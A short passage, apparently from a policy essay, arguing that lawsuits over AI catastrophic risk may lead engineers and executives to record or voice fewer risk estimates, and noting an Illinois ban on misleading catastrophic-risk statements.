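Lawsuits may also affect what companies write down. If an engineer's private estimate of the chance of disaster can be shown to a jury, lawyers will advise engineers not to record one, leaving evaluators with less to read. The nonprofits' suit creates a similar problem for public statements, because the plaintiffs use the executives' warnings against them and would have had less to quote if the executives had never mentioned the danger. Illinois bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements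 made in good faith. The ban may apply to an executive who gives a false reassurance, but it does not require a worried executive to speak.
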